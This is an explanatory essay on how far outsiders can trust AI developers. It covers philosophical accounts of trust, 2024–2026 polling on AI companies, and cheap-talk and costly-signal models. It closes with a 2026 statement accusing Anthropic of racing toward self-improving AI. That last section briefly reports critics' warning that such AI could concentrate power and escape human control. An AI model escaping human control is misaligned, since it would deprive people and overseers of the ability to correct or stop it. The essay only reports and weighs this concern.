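# Trust between AI developers and their outside critics, evaluators and regulators: how it is lost and repaired

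## What it means to trust an AI company

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They train these systems on their own computers, test them largely with their own staff, and mostly decide for themselves when a system is ready for use. Outsiders see the finished product and whatever the company chooses to publish or is legally required to publish. Anyone who wants to know whether a new system is dangerous, or whether its maker behaves responsibly, therefore has to rely on the company for much of the answer. Researchers, officials and campaigners have argued for years about how far to believe what these companies say.

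People in that argument use "trust" for several attitudes. Some mean that they expect the company to behave well, some that they approve of its aims, and some that they have stopped asking questions. Philosophers and management scholars have spent about forty years distinguishing such attitudes, mostly with friends, employees and babysitters in mind. Their distinctions also apply to AI developers, with a few changes.

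### Who takes what on a company's word

Outside evaluators are organisations other than the developer that test its models or examine its practices, such as METR, an American non-profit, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They have more access than most outsiders, but they usually work with the model the developer gives them, for as long as the developer allows. They cannot easily confirm that customers, or the company's own researchers, will use the same version under the same safeguards. Safety critics are the researchers, campaigners, journalists and former employees who argue that developers take too much risk. They work mostly from published documents and released products, and occasionally from leaks. Regulators may have legal power to demand records, but they have to know that a record exists before they can ask for it, and they often need the company's engineers to explain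 it. The public has little information beyond the products themselves and the news.

How much outsiders can check depends on the subject. Test results are the easiest. Anyone can rerun a public benchmark on a released model, but not a test whose questions the developer keeps secret (because they concern biological weapons, for example) or a test on a version that was never released. Internal incidents are harder to check, because a year with no accidents and a year with a concealed one look the same from outside. Developers have a decent reason to keep quiet about security, since a full account of how they guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would help a thief. Nobody can directly inspect a company's motives, and its plans concern events that haven't happened yet. Even its leaders may not know what they will do if a rival releases a stronger system.

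Developers publish much of what they say about safety in two kinds of document, safety frameworks and model cards. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an early example. A model card, also called a system card, is a report on a model's capabilities, tests and risks, published with the model. The developer chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes up the results.

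Readers of a framework, which consists mainly of promises, have to believe that the company will keep them. A model card consists mainly of factual claims, and trusting those means believing that the company is being honest and has its facts right.

How much a reader needs to trust a company also depends on how the reader gets information about it. In *Trusting groups* (2023), the philosopher Matthew Bennett imagines a town that suspects its factory of polluting the water. A resident can accept the owner's public statements, read the evidence the owner filed with the environmental regulator, or collect some waste water and test it. Only the test doesn't depend on what the owner chooses to present. For an AI developer, the equivalents are a blog post, the data in a model card, and an independent test of the released model. Most outsiders cannot test an unreleased model.

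### Relying on someone without trusting them

The moral philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), using the example of a local shop where a poisoner has tampered with the food. Customers may keep shopping there because they have to eat. They may rely on new security guards to deter the poisoner, and on the shopkeeper's concern for profit to make him careful. They trust the shopkeeper only if they also count on his good will, meaning that he wants them not to be harmed. Baier tested the difference by looking at what happens when things go wrong. Kant's neighbours are supposed to have told the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down, because he had never been keeping time for their sake.

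Trust on this account is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". One party trusts another *with* something, so the question "Do you trust OpenAI?" is incomplete until it specifies what OpenAI is being trusted with, such as customer data, accurate test reports or the decision to build a more powerful system. The trusted party also gets some discretion over how to look after the thing, and can abuse that discretion even with the best intentions. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kindly he meant it. An AI company that hid an alarming test result to spare people worry would be abusing its discretion in the same way.

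The good-will account of trust fits friends better than firms, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* points out that people trust strangers without supposing that the strangers care about them. A confidence trickster, meanwhile, relies on a victim's good will without trusting the victim. If "good will" is stretched to cover any decent motive, it explains very little. Baier later accepted that the account does not easily extend to organisations.

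The political scientist Russell Hardin developed an account of trust that doesn't depend on warmth. *Trust and Trustworthiness* (Hardin, 2002) opens with the idea that I trust you because you value our continuing relationship, which gives you reasons of your own to take my interests into account. Hardin calls this encapsulated interest, meaning that my interests become part of yours. A developer that sells to the same hospitals year after year fits the description well. It wants them to renew their contracts, so it has its own reason to meet their need for accurate information.

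The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for Hardin's account with the example of an employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well, but only because he wants to keep them near him for his sexual daydreams. He values the relationship and serves many of their interests, yet they would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew why. Hardin's account seems to capture reliability but not all of trustworthiness. The account also applies only partly to AI developers. A hospital can cancel its contract with a developer, but a person who has never bought anything from the developer has nothing to withhold and may still bear the risk of its accidents. And a developer that expected soon to be too powerful to need customers would lose the reason for restraint that Hardin describes.

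The philosopher Katherine Hawley left motive out of the definition. In her 2014 paper on trust, distrust and commitment, which *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* quotes and criticises, A trusts B to do something when A believes B has a commitment to do it and relies on B to keep that commitment. A distrusts B when A believes B has the commitment but does not rely on B to keep it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates the difference between trust and reliance with a colleague who reliably brings too much lunch to work. You can rely on the colleague for leftovers, but this isn't trust, because the colleague hasn't promised you any.

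On Hawley's account, many dealings call for neither trust nor distrust. Her example is two armed strangers who meet in the desert of the Wild West, with no law or truce to bind them. Each may predict whether the other will shoot, but neither has committed not to, so the one who shoots shows many vices without being untrustworthy. In the same way, a company that has never committed to publishing its security audits is not untrustworthy for keeping them private. Critics may have excellent reasons for wanting to see the audits, but they can't fairly say the company broke its word. Whether a company has broken its word therefore depends on what counts as a commitment. Hawley allows for implicit commitments and for ones that come with a role, and a critic can argue that anyone who builds a dangerous technology thereby takes on duties of candour. A company that sees itself as bound only by its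 published promises will disagree, and the two sides can then accuse each other of bad faith even though they agree on all the facts.

Hawley's definition needed two repairs, one of which concerns a person's reason for not relying on someone. *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* describes a shopper who knows that an online retailer will keep its promise to deliver by Christmas, but buys from a local store to support it. She plainly doesn't distrust the retailer, but Hawley's wording implies that she does, because she recognises its commitment and does not rely on it. Distrust also requires that the person hold back *because of* doubts about whether the other will deliver. A ministry that buys a rival's model because it costs less has therefore not expressed distrust of the company it passed over.

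The other repair comes from Bennett, who concludes that trusting someone means expecting them to act because of the commitment itself. Suppose a friend promises to meet you at the pub, forgets, and turns up anyway because she made the same promise to someone else. She did what she said she would do, but that tells you nothing about whether to count on her next time. Safety frameworks produce many similar cases. If a developer commits to adding safeguards once its models reach a certain capability, and they never reach it, the developer hasn't broken its commitment, but it hasn't shown what it would do under pressure either.

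Trust can be defined as relying on someone to do something because one believes they are able and committed to do it, while being unable to check fully. The definition includes the limit on checking because people who have guarantees or proofs do not need to trust, as the philosopher Onora O'Neill said in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002), an excerpt from her BBC lectures. Reliance alone is counting on something to happen, for whatever reason. Distrust is the belief that someone will not meet a commitment, which is stronger than having no opinion.

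Trust differs from both confidence and hope. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann reserved "confidence" for cases where a person never considers the alternative, like someone who leaves the house each morning without a weapon. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) follows him on this point. Most people who type a medical question into a chatbot probably have confidence in this sense. They begin to trust the developer when it occurs to them that it might misuse the question and they type it anyway. Hope requires less than trust, since a person can hope for an outcome without planning on it. Parents sometimes lend a teenager the car while believing that the teenager may well abuse the favour, in the hope that being relied on will teach responsibility. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. A government that accepts voluntary safety pledges from companies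 it does not much believe may be doing the same thing.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

The management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that it will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. Predictability is not enough for trust. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, so nobody brings him any. Cooperation does not require trust either, because people will work with a colleague they do not trust if a powerful manager would punish that colleague for any betrayal.

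In Mayer and colleagues' model, a combination of three qualities makes someone worth the risk of trusting. Ability is competence in a particular domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the trusted party wants to do good to the person trusting them. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person trusting finds acceptable. The model was meant to describe one individual's trust in another at work, so applying it to a whole company stretches it, but is still useful.

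Ability varies by task. A developer can be excellent at training models and mediocre at securing them, so praise for its research is no evidence of good security. Benevolence is hard to apply to a company with millions of customers and billions of bystanders, whose interests conflict. The definition of integrity matters most for the dispute between developers and critics, because it requires principles to be acceptable as well as consistent. A developer might sincerely believe that careful people should build powerful AI before careless people do, and act on that belief for years. People who share the principle will see integrity, but those who think nobody should build such systems yet will see a company faithfully following a principle they reject, and kept promises will not change their minds. Part of what people call a loss of trust in AI companies is a disagreement of this kind, which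 better evidence of honesty would not resolve.

### Three invented companies

The distinctions are easier to judge on cases simple enough to argue about. Take three made-up developers called Alder, Birch and Cedar.

Alder's leaders believe that AI could do great harm, and they sincerely promise a month of safety tests before every release. Then a rival releases a stronger model, customers start to leave, and Alder cuts the month to a week. If Alder announces the cut, it remains a trustworthy source of information about itself. But it was not trustworthy in promising a month of tests, even though its leaders meant what they said. Hawley writes that trustworthiness requires us to "ensure that our commitments do not outstrip our actions", and anyone in Alder's business could have foreseen pressure from rivals. Alder's defenders can answer that nobody foresees everything, and that the world might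 be worse off if a less careful firm took the market. These arguments may well excuse the decision, but they give outsiders no reason to count on Alder's next promise. To give them one, Alder would have to promise less or make it expensive for itself to break the promise.

Birch shares everything it knows, but it knows too little. Its model cards report real results from badly designed tests, and its staff leave passwords in shared documents. Readers can trust Birch to say what it believes but should not trust it to be right. Its openness makes this fault easier to deal with, because a competent outsider can find the errors and point them out. If Birch keeps publishing safety conclusions after experts have shown it that its tests cannot support them, however, its problem is no longer only a lack of ability. Hawley counts reckless testimony, given without regard to whether it is true, as ethically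 culpable alongside lying.

Cedar wants money. It reports every accident to the authorities within the legal deadline because the fine for silence would hurt it more than the embarrassment of reporting. This makes Cedar reliable about accident reports, but not trustworthy, even about those. Bennett says that during the Covid pandemic one could similarly count on drug companies' profit motive to produce a vaccine quickly, and sensibly do so without trusting the companies. This kind of reliance depends on the law and its enforcement, so outsiders can't count on Cedar to report an accident if the law has a gap or Cedar's lawyers judge that nobody will ever find out.

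Still, a regulator who needs only accident reports might do better with Cedar under a strict law than with Alder under none. Trustworthiness is more valuable than reliability mainly where nobody can write the rule in advance or check whether people follow it, as in many areas of AI development. Even a strict law doesn't remove the need for trust. Cedar's good behaviour depends on inspectors who are competent and cannot be bribed, so the public now has to trust the inspectorate instead of the company. O'Neill makes this point more generally about auditors, examiners and police, who exist to make others trustworthy but may not be trustworthy themselves.

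In a good year, all three companies look much the same. Each publishes a framework and a model card and professes concern for safety. This similarity is unsurprising. O'Neill argues in a lecture to auditors, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, that the untrustworthy have to hide their untrustworthiness, because a false commitment that people could easily detect would fail.

### Whether a company is the kind of thing one can trust

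Some people think it is a category mistake to talk about trusting an AI company, because a company is a collection of executives, employees, board members and investors who want different things. The chief executive who made a promise may leave next year, new investors may have other priorities, and the researchers who cared most about safety may resign. On this view, one can trust or distrust particular people and predict what the organisation will do, but it makes no sense to trust "Anthropic" or "Google".

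The most careful philosophical argument related to this objection is in Hawley's *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017). Hawley accepts that groups act, but thinks we would not lose much by judging them as reliable or unreliable and leaving out trust. When a person tells you something, she stands behind her words, and some philosophers think that this assurance gives you a special reason to believe her. Hawley suggests that a company's statement is instead produced by internal procedures, much as a complicated machine produces a reading. We can hold the designers and operators responsible for keeping the machine accurate without treating its readings as assurances. The company's spokesperson doesn't give her own assurance either, because her job is to speak for the organisation.

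People do feel betrayed by companies. Hawley thinks it would be more fitting to direct that feeling at the individuals who helped produce the misleading report, even if we do not know who they are, just as you can resent whoever wrote graffiti on your front door. Where no individual is at fault, people can be angry about living in a society whose institutions work so badly. Hawley adds that the language of trustworthiness is useful among individuals because we have no general right to demand that other people be reliable, whereas we can demand it of institutions, "or at least we can require this of our public institutions".

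That qualification matters a great deal for AI developers because they are private companies. Hawley's proposal works well where a law requires them to be reliable, but where no law does, outsiders have only an undertaking to rely on, as they would when dealing with another person. Hawley did not consider the arguments conclusive and claimed only to have shifted the burden of proof.

Bennett argues that groups choose their words and can choose them to deceive, which no measuring instrument does. He points to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports cite more evidence than most readers have the time or training to examine. Those readers either take the panel's word or learn very little from its reports. Most readers of a model card are in the same position.

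BP's negligence in the Deepwater Horizon disaster killed eleven workers and caused widespread anger, but Bennett concedes that a corporation may be unable to feel the guilt that such anger demands. Other philosophers dispute that corporations lack this capacity. Bennett argues that trust does not depend on the possibility of resentment. It requires that the trusted party can make commitments, understand and act on them, and respond when others offer reasons. Companies make commitments when they sign contracts and accept the rules of their industry. They can generally work out what a regulation demands and take steps to comply. As evidence that groups respond to reasons, Bennett cites trade unions, whose members argue with the union about strategy while still trusting it. *Political Trust Commitment and Responsiveness*, a 2019 paper on trust in government, also emphasises commitments. It argues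 that judging officials mainly means asking what commitments they have and whether they are fulfilling them, and only secondarily whether they want to serve your interests.

Staff turnover also counts against the objection, even though it looks like the best evidence for it. Bennett notes that people can stay confident in an institution after all its staff change, or without knowing the name of anyone who works there. They can also admire every member of an organisation and still expect it to fail because of its bureaucracy. If judgements about a group can differ from judgements about its members in either direction, the group is not just shorthand for the members.

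The objection is partly right. To predict what a developer will do next year, it is more useful to ask who controls the board and what they stand to gain than to ask whether the company is good. But a company's promises can still bind it after the people who made them leave, just as a loan still binds a borrower that appoints a new chief executive. This requires something in the organisation that upholds the promise, such as a contract, a charter, a board with the power to refuse, or a procedure that staff follow without being reminded. A promise that rests only on a founder's convictions is only the founder's promise. Outsiders can therefore ask what would hold a company to its promise if everyone who made it left, before asking whether the company means it.

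Trust can also take a less demanding form, which everyone agrees applies to things as well as people. Nguyen (2022), in *Trust as an unquestioning attitude*, describes it as relying on something while no longer deliberating about whether it is reliable. Employees and customers of AI developers surely come to trust the company this way, as people can with anything they use every day. This saves them a lot of effort, but it also makes them likely to be slow to notice that the company has changed.

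### Trust in the right place

In *How to trust intelligently*, a republished talk, O'Neill (2013) argues that sensible people want to trust those who deserve it and mistrust those who do not. They judge by whether the other party is reliable, competent and honest in the matter at hand. Companies and governments often speak as if the goal were to increase trust in AI, but O'Neill calls the general aim of having more trust "a stupid aim". Misplaced trust and misplaced mistrust both do damage. In the lecture on audit, O'Neill gives the examples of professional investors who gave billions to Bernard Madoff and parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, exposing their own and other people's children to measles.

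Opinion polls about AI companies are poor evidence on this question because they measure attitudes towards a type of institution, and even a widely shared attitude can be mistaken. What people do is better evidence than what they tell pollsters, but only where they have a choice. Someone who dislikes the tap water can boil it, but nobody can opt out of a public harm, as O'Neill observed in 2002. We therefore can't infer either trust or distrust from the fact that people carry on with their lives while companies build powerful AI.

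More disclosure is not enough to establish trust either. O'Neill noticed that British institutions had become steadily more accountable on paper over two or three decades, while polls reported falling trust in them. This is a correlation, and O'Neill doubted whether people actually trusted institutions less or only said they did. But the mechanisms she described are plausible. Schools that the government ranks by exam results have a reason to pick the easier exam. A developer that outsiders judge by whether it publishes a model card has a reason to publish a long one, which takes less work than running better tests. And even accurate reports, if written for specialists, give everyone else no usable basis for a decision.

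Evidence can justify trust in a company that later turns out not to have deserved it, so the people it let down did not necessarily judge badly. People can also distrust a company that deserves their trust, and this mistake is easier to overlook because it seldom makes the news. For example, developers sometimes warn the public that their own systems are dangerous, and a critic who has decided in advance that every such warning is marketing will also dismiss a true one.

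## How far the public trusts AI companies and governments

Most Americans doubt that companies will handle AI responsibly, and even more doubt that their government can regulate it. The non-partisan Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Some 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Confidence here is looser than trust, since few respondents can have had a particular commitment in mind.

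Within these totals, Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions. The table shows the percentage of each party with little or no confidence, from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. Each party's figures include people who lean towards it.

| Little or no confidence in | Group | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US government to regulate AI effectively | All adults | 62% | 67% |
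| | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| | Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | All adults | 59% | 59% |
| | Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| | Democrats | 59% | 65% |

Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president between the two surveys, which is probably the main reason the parties switched positions on the government. Many people seem to answer questions about "the US government" based on who runs it. Answers about companies shifted in the same directions, but less, perhaps because some people now associate the technology industry with the president. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) quotes an independent voter from Maine who thought Trump's tax plan made sense given that Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had attended his inauguration.

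### The technology, its makers, its business users and its regulators

People's views of AI, of a particular chatbot and of the company that makes it can differ, but press reports often treat them as one attitude. Pew's question about companies also combines views of firms that develop AI with views of firms that only use it. Other polls separate these attitudes better, though their wordings differ too much for exact comparison.

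Pew Research Center has tracked attitudes to AI itself since 2021, asking Americans whether its growing use in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that 37% were more concerned in 2021 and 38% in 2022. The figure jumped to 52% in 2023, as ChatGPT spread, and stayed between 50% and 52% through the latest reading in June 2026.

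Polls from autumn 2026 found the public uneasy about how fast AI was developing. AP-NORC, a polling centre at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too quickly in the US, and 8% thought too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Pew then surveyed 5,273 adults from 12 to 18 October. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that a larger share than before worried about the pace, and that the shares expecting AI to harm the environment and schools rose sharply.

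AI companies are unpopular too. In July 2026 Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, found that 23% of respondents viewed them favourably and 65% unfavourably. It polled only in closely contested congressional districts, so these are not national figures. In the same survey, 65% agreed with a statement that described AI chief executives as part of "a corrupt elite" and accused them of selling addictive products and manipulating politics. Because the wording was so loaded, that result mostly shows how many people are willing to endorse an angry statement.

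Many people, especially the young, also distrust individual AI executives. In August 2026 the broadcaster CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted "to act responsibly on AI". *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 69% did not trust Sam Altman of OpenAI, 70% did not trust Musk and 71% did not trust Zuckerberg. *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (The News International, 2026) puts the figure for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at more than three in four.

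Some of these answers may reflect the lack of an opinion rather than distrust. Amodei is much less famous than Zuckerberg, and Pew found in February that only 6% of adults used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. People who have never heard of someone may well choose "don't trust" because they have no reason to trust him. The investor Peter Thiel is a clearer example. In the CNBC survey, 79% of young adults did not trust him, but when Navigator Research asked a national sample in June 2026, only 31% had any opinion of him. The two polls covered different age groups, but that can hardly explain the whole difference. Pew usually avoids this problem by letting people answer "not sure", and one of its researchers told the podcast 80,000 Hours that around a fifth of people do so on some AI questions.

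Businesses that use AI are a much broader category than AI companies, and include banks, retailers and employers. In 2026 the polling company Gallup and Bentley University found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Trust had risen gradually over the previous two years, and even after this small drop it remained somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, however, trust fell from 30% to 20% in one year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

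The public trusts regulators little more than companies. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats to handle AI better, 21% trusted the Republicans, and 39% said neither party would do a good job. But people who doubt the government may still want it to regulate AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in October, found that 66% wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025. Asked to pick the three entities they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% included independent experts from outside government and industry. A new federal agency came next with 33%, while 21% chose AI companies and 17% trusted nobody on the list. The experts' lead is encouraging for outside evaluators, but respondents were choosing experts in the abstract, without having to say who would appoint or pay them.

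### Using AI without trusting it

In February 2026, 49% of US adults told Pew that they used AI chatbots, and roughly a quarter used them daily. In 2024, 33% said they used them, although Pew worded the question differently then. Use grew substantially, but the national total for confidence in companies did not change. YouGov (2026) similarly found in the same month that 63% of Americans had used AI, while 58% trusted it not much or not at all.

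Pew found that 57% of people under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older people. But adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society, with 48% saying so.

Frequent users of AI are somewhat more positive about it than other people, but more of them expect it to have a negative effect on the country than a positive one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026. Its *AI W38 Topline* reports that 23% of heavy users expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over ten years and 34% a negative one. Among non-users the figures were 11% and 46%. Experience with AI may improve people's opinion of it, or people who already like it may use it more, and a single survey cannot show which.

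People have ordinary reasons to use AI they do not trust. An uninsured woman in North Carolina told a Navigator focus group that she sends ChatGPT pictures of her freckles to ask whether she should see a doctor. Like the customers of Baier's poisoned shop, she has few alternatives; her other option was to call her mother. Other people use a chatbot for tasks where mistakes do little harm, or check what it tells them. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that only 9% of adults were extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable and factual.

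A developer's number of users is therefore poor evidence of public trust. Not using chatbots is also weak evidence of distrust. Among Americans who don't use them, 60% say the reason is a lack of interest, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*.

### Other countries and AI experts

The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 32 countries in 2026, and its *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* groups the US with Canada, Australia and Great Britain as more nervous and less excited about AI than other countries. Americans were the most likely to expect AI to make their country's economy worse. These comparisons measure attitudes toward the technology, and they don't separate the possible reasons for those attitudes. People may be excited about AI because they trust companies, because they trust their government to control companies, or because they expect to get richer.

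About three in five Britons dislike the big AI companies, according to Hale (2026), *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. But YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. Polls that cover only AI companies lack this comparison, so readers can't tell from them how much of the hostility is specific to AI.

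AI experts are far more hopeful than the public about the technology. In earlier Pew research, 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The Next Web reports that 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected a positive effect on how people do their jobs. Experts know more about what the systems can do, but people who expect a technology to do good are also more likely to make a career of it, and many experts earn their living from AI. These questions also do not measure trust in companies. An expert can expect AI to be wonderful for medicine and still doubt that a given developer tests its models properly.

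### Why trust is low

In an August 2026 post on X, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison 2026), Amodei responded to the charge that AI leaders had frightened the public by warning about their own products. He agreed that the public has a negative view of AI but called the cause "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He argued that ordinary people distrust companies, governments and the technology industry for reasons that go back decades, and that AI is just the latest case. He did not think a cheerful marketing campaign would help, and wrote that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered the great benefits they promised.

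The first half of this view has some support. AP-NORC found that trust in federal government information fell between 2024 and 2026 on subjects that have little to do with AI, from 26% to 16% on health care and from 21% to 12% on the environment. The young adults in the CNBC survey gave Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg nearly identical scores, although the three run very different companies with different records. They may have been judging a type of person more than three individuals. The explanation could still be true even though it is convenient for Amodei, since it puts most of the blame on events before Anthropic existed.

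Old distrust cannot fully explain the concern about AI, because it already existed in 2021, when far fewer Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. Something about AI must have brought the distrust out. Amodei's remedy is also doubtful. He thinks most people find the promise to cure cancer deceptive, but Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that 57% already expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research, while only 17% expected its overall impact on the country to be positive. Many people evidently believe in the medical benefits and remain pessimistic. An actual cure would no doubt impress them more than the prospect of one, but it would be stronger evidence of the company's ability than of whether it keeps its promises.

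Fear for jobs may be a more specific cause, and it rose along with distrust in 2026. Gallup found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 62% to 75% while their trust in businesses fell by ten points. In Navigator's October poll, 49% of people who felt uneasy about their own finances or the national economy were anxious about AI, compared with 29% of those who felt secure. These are correlations, and they may arise because some people answer every question pessimistically.

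Fear of losing a job is also different from distrust. A worker may dread an AI company because she believes it can build what it has announced. Both attitudes appear in people's views of what companies want. In May 2026 CBS News and YouGov asked 2,064 adults why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities named gaining power and replacing human workers as reasons, and smaller majorities named scientific and medical advances. Many respondents must have given both kinds of reason. They seem to think that AI companies want to do some good but will not put the public's interests first.

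The remaining possible cause is a lapse by a particular company, meaning something it did or failed to do that gives people reason to trust it less. In a Quinnipiac University poll published in March 2026, 76% of respondents said companies were not transparent enough about how they use AI, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. But this complaint is about companies in general and isn't tied to a particular event.

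The trends from Pew and Gallup do not show that any particular lapse reduced trust either. Pew's figure for companies was the same in 2024 and 2026. Republicans became more confident and Democrats less, but a scandal would not obviously have that effect. Gallup did record a fall, but it asks its question once a year, and too much else happened in that year to attribute the fall to one company's conduct. To measure the effect of a lapse, a pollster would have to ask about the company by name shortly before and after the news broke, and ask about a rival at the same times to allow for changes in the general mood. It would also help to know how many respondents had heard the news.

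## When a company's stated motives are evidence of its real ones

Most Americans think AI companies want both power and medical advances, and they could be right about both. Outsiders have to infer a company's motives from what it says and does, knowing that a company with bad motives would try to seem to have good ones. Economists have studied this kind of inference since the 1970s, mostly with job applicants and expert advisers in mind.

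### Cheap talk and costly signals

A statement is cheap talk if making it is no harder or riskier when it is false than when it is true. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much an informed party can convey this way to someone with different interests. Their analysis applies to a developer reporting to a regulator. Suppose the developer knows how safe its AI model is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the regulator, which considers every value equally likely, wants to grant exactly as much freedom as the true value warrants. The developer always wants 0.1 more than that. The regulator can't believe exact scores, because if it did, a developer whose model was at 0.5 would report 0.6.

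The developer can still give a rough report, such as whether the model is above or below 0.3. If it says "below", the regulator treats the model as 0.15, the average of that range, and if it says "above", as 0.65. A developer whose model is at 0.2 wants it treated as 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it tells the truth. As the two sides' interests move apart, the messages have to become vaguer, and once the gap reaches 0.25 they carry no information. Cheap talk can therefore be informative, but only when the two sides want nearly the same thing.

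A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive for someone who lacked the motive it is meant to show. Michael Spence introduced the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), where employers cannot see how productive an applicant is. Suppose productive workers are worth a wage of 2 and other workers a wage of 1, and a course of study costs productive workers 0.75 and the others 1.5. If employers pay 2 to anyone who has taken the course and 1 to everyone else, only productive workers gain by taking it, so the course identifies them even if it teaches them nothing.

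The signal works because its cost differs between the two groups. If the course cost everyone 0.75, everyone would take it and employers would learn nothing from it. When the hidden quality is a motive, the groups usually differ in how much they benefit from the signal. A company that wants to prevent harm values the safety it gives up money for, while a company that doesn't care needs some other return, such as good publicity. An expensive act is therefore weak evidence of good motives if the publicity alone would have justified the expense.

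### How much a statement should change your mind

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, makes this more exact. Compare a sincere company, which believes its warnings and wants to prevent harm, with an insincere one, which says the same things for commercial reasons. In odds form, the rule is:

odds of sincerity after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a sincere company would produce the evidence, divided by the probability that an insincere one would. Suppose you think a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere, and it announces that safety is its highest priority. If 98% of sincere companies and 95% of insincere ones would announce this, the ratio is 1.03, and your probability that the company is sincere rises from 50% to 51%. Silence would be stronger evidence. Only 2% of sincere companies would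 say nothing, compared with 5% of insincere ones, so the ratio would be 0.4 and the probability would fall to 29%.

Now suppose the company does something that 60% of sincere companies would do but only 10% of insincere ones. The ratio is 6, and the probability that the company is sincere rises to 86%. Nobody knows the true percentages for AI companies. The rule is useful mainly because it shows where people disagree, usually over how likely an insincere company would be to do the same thing.

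Likelihood ratios from several pieces of evidence can be multiplied together only if the pieces are independent. Ten blog posts about safety from one communications team are therefore only slightly stronger evidence than one.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that it had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The signatories argue that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build self-improving AI (AI that builds better AI), despite warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. They say Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, while it has weakened its safety pledges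 and lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the signatories include both AI safety researchers and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Agreement among opponents is better evidence than agreement among allies, because opponents are less likely to share a bias. But most signatories have no inside knowledge of Anthropic, and a few run AI companies of their own. A retired professor also risks fairly little by signing.

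Nobody disputes that Anthropic warns of the danger. Anthropic's best objection is that the signatories leave out a condition. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. On that view, a company can warn about a technology and build it without contradiction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

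Anthropic's own share prospectus gives good support to the charge that the company is racing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads self-improvement as the core of the business plan and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. The company's defence goes back to its founding. Anthropic argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that some of the worst problems may appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need such models to study them. Amodei adds that a leading company can pull its competitors towards better practices, which he calls a "race to the top". He defended this strategy in a post on X in October 2026, saying that it works only for a company at the frontier (described in Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

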